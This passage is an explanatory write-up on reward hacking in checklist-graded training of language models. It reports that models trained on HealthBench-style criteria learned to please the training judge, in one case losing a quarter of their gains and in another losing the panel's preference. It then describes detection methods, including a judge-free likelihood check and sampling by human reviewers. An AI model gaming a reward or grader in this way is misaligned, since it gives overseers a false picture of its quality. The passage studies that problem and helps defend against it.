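Unseen tests can reveal behaviour that works only on the training prompts or for the training judge, but new prompts don't help much if the test has the same gap as the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving to 0.316, although the panel preferred the original model's responses when it judged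 without a checklist. HealthBench may have missed this because 76% of its own weight is on criteria that reward including something.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes responses with the checklist in its prompt, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write them with and without the checklist. As the model learns the checklist's requirements, the two probabilities move closer together. This measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's checklist score and peaked within 100 training steps of it. It can therefore help researchers decide when to stop training, but it doesn't cover requirements that the checklist leaves out.

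Human reviewers can notice a fault that nobody thought to write down. They are also needed to check the automatic judges. The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as much as human graders agreed with one another. Moskovitz and colleagues describe regular human ratings during training as simple but expensive. Stopping training when the ratings fall is difficult when the reward has several components, because each can become unreliable at a different time.

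Reviewers who can't read every response can estimate how often the system fails from a random sample. They should also read some of the highest-scoring responses, because Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work that found reward errors to be most serious there.
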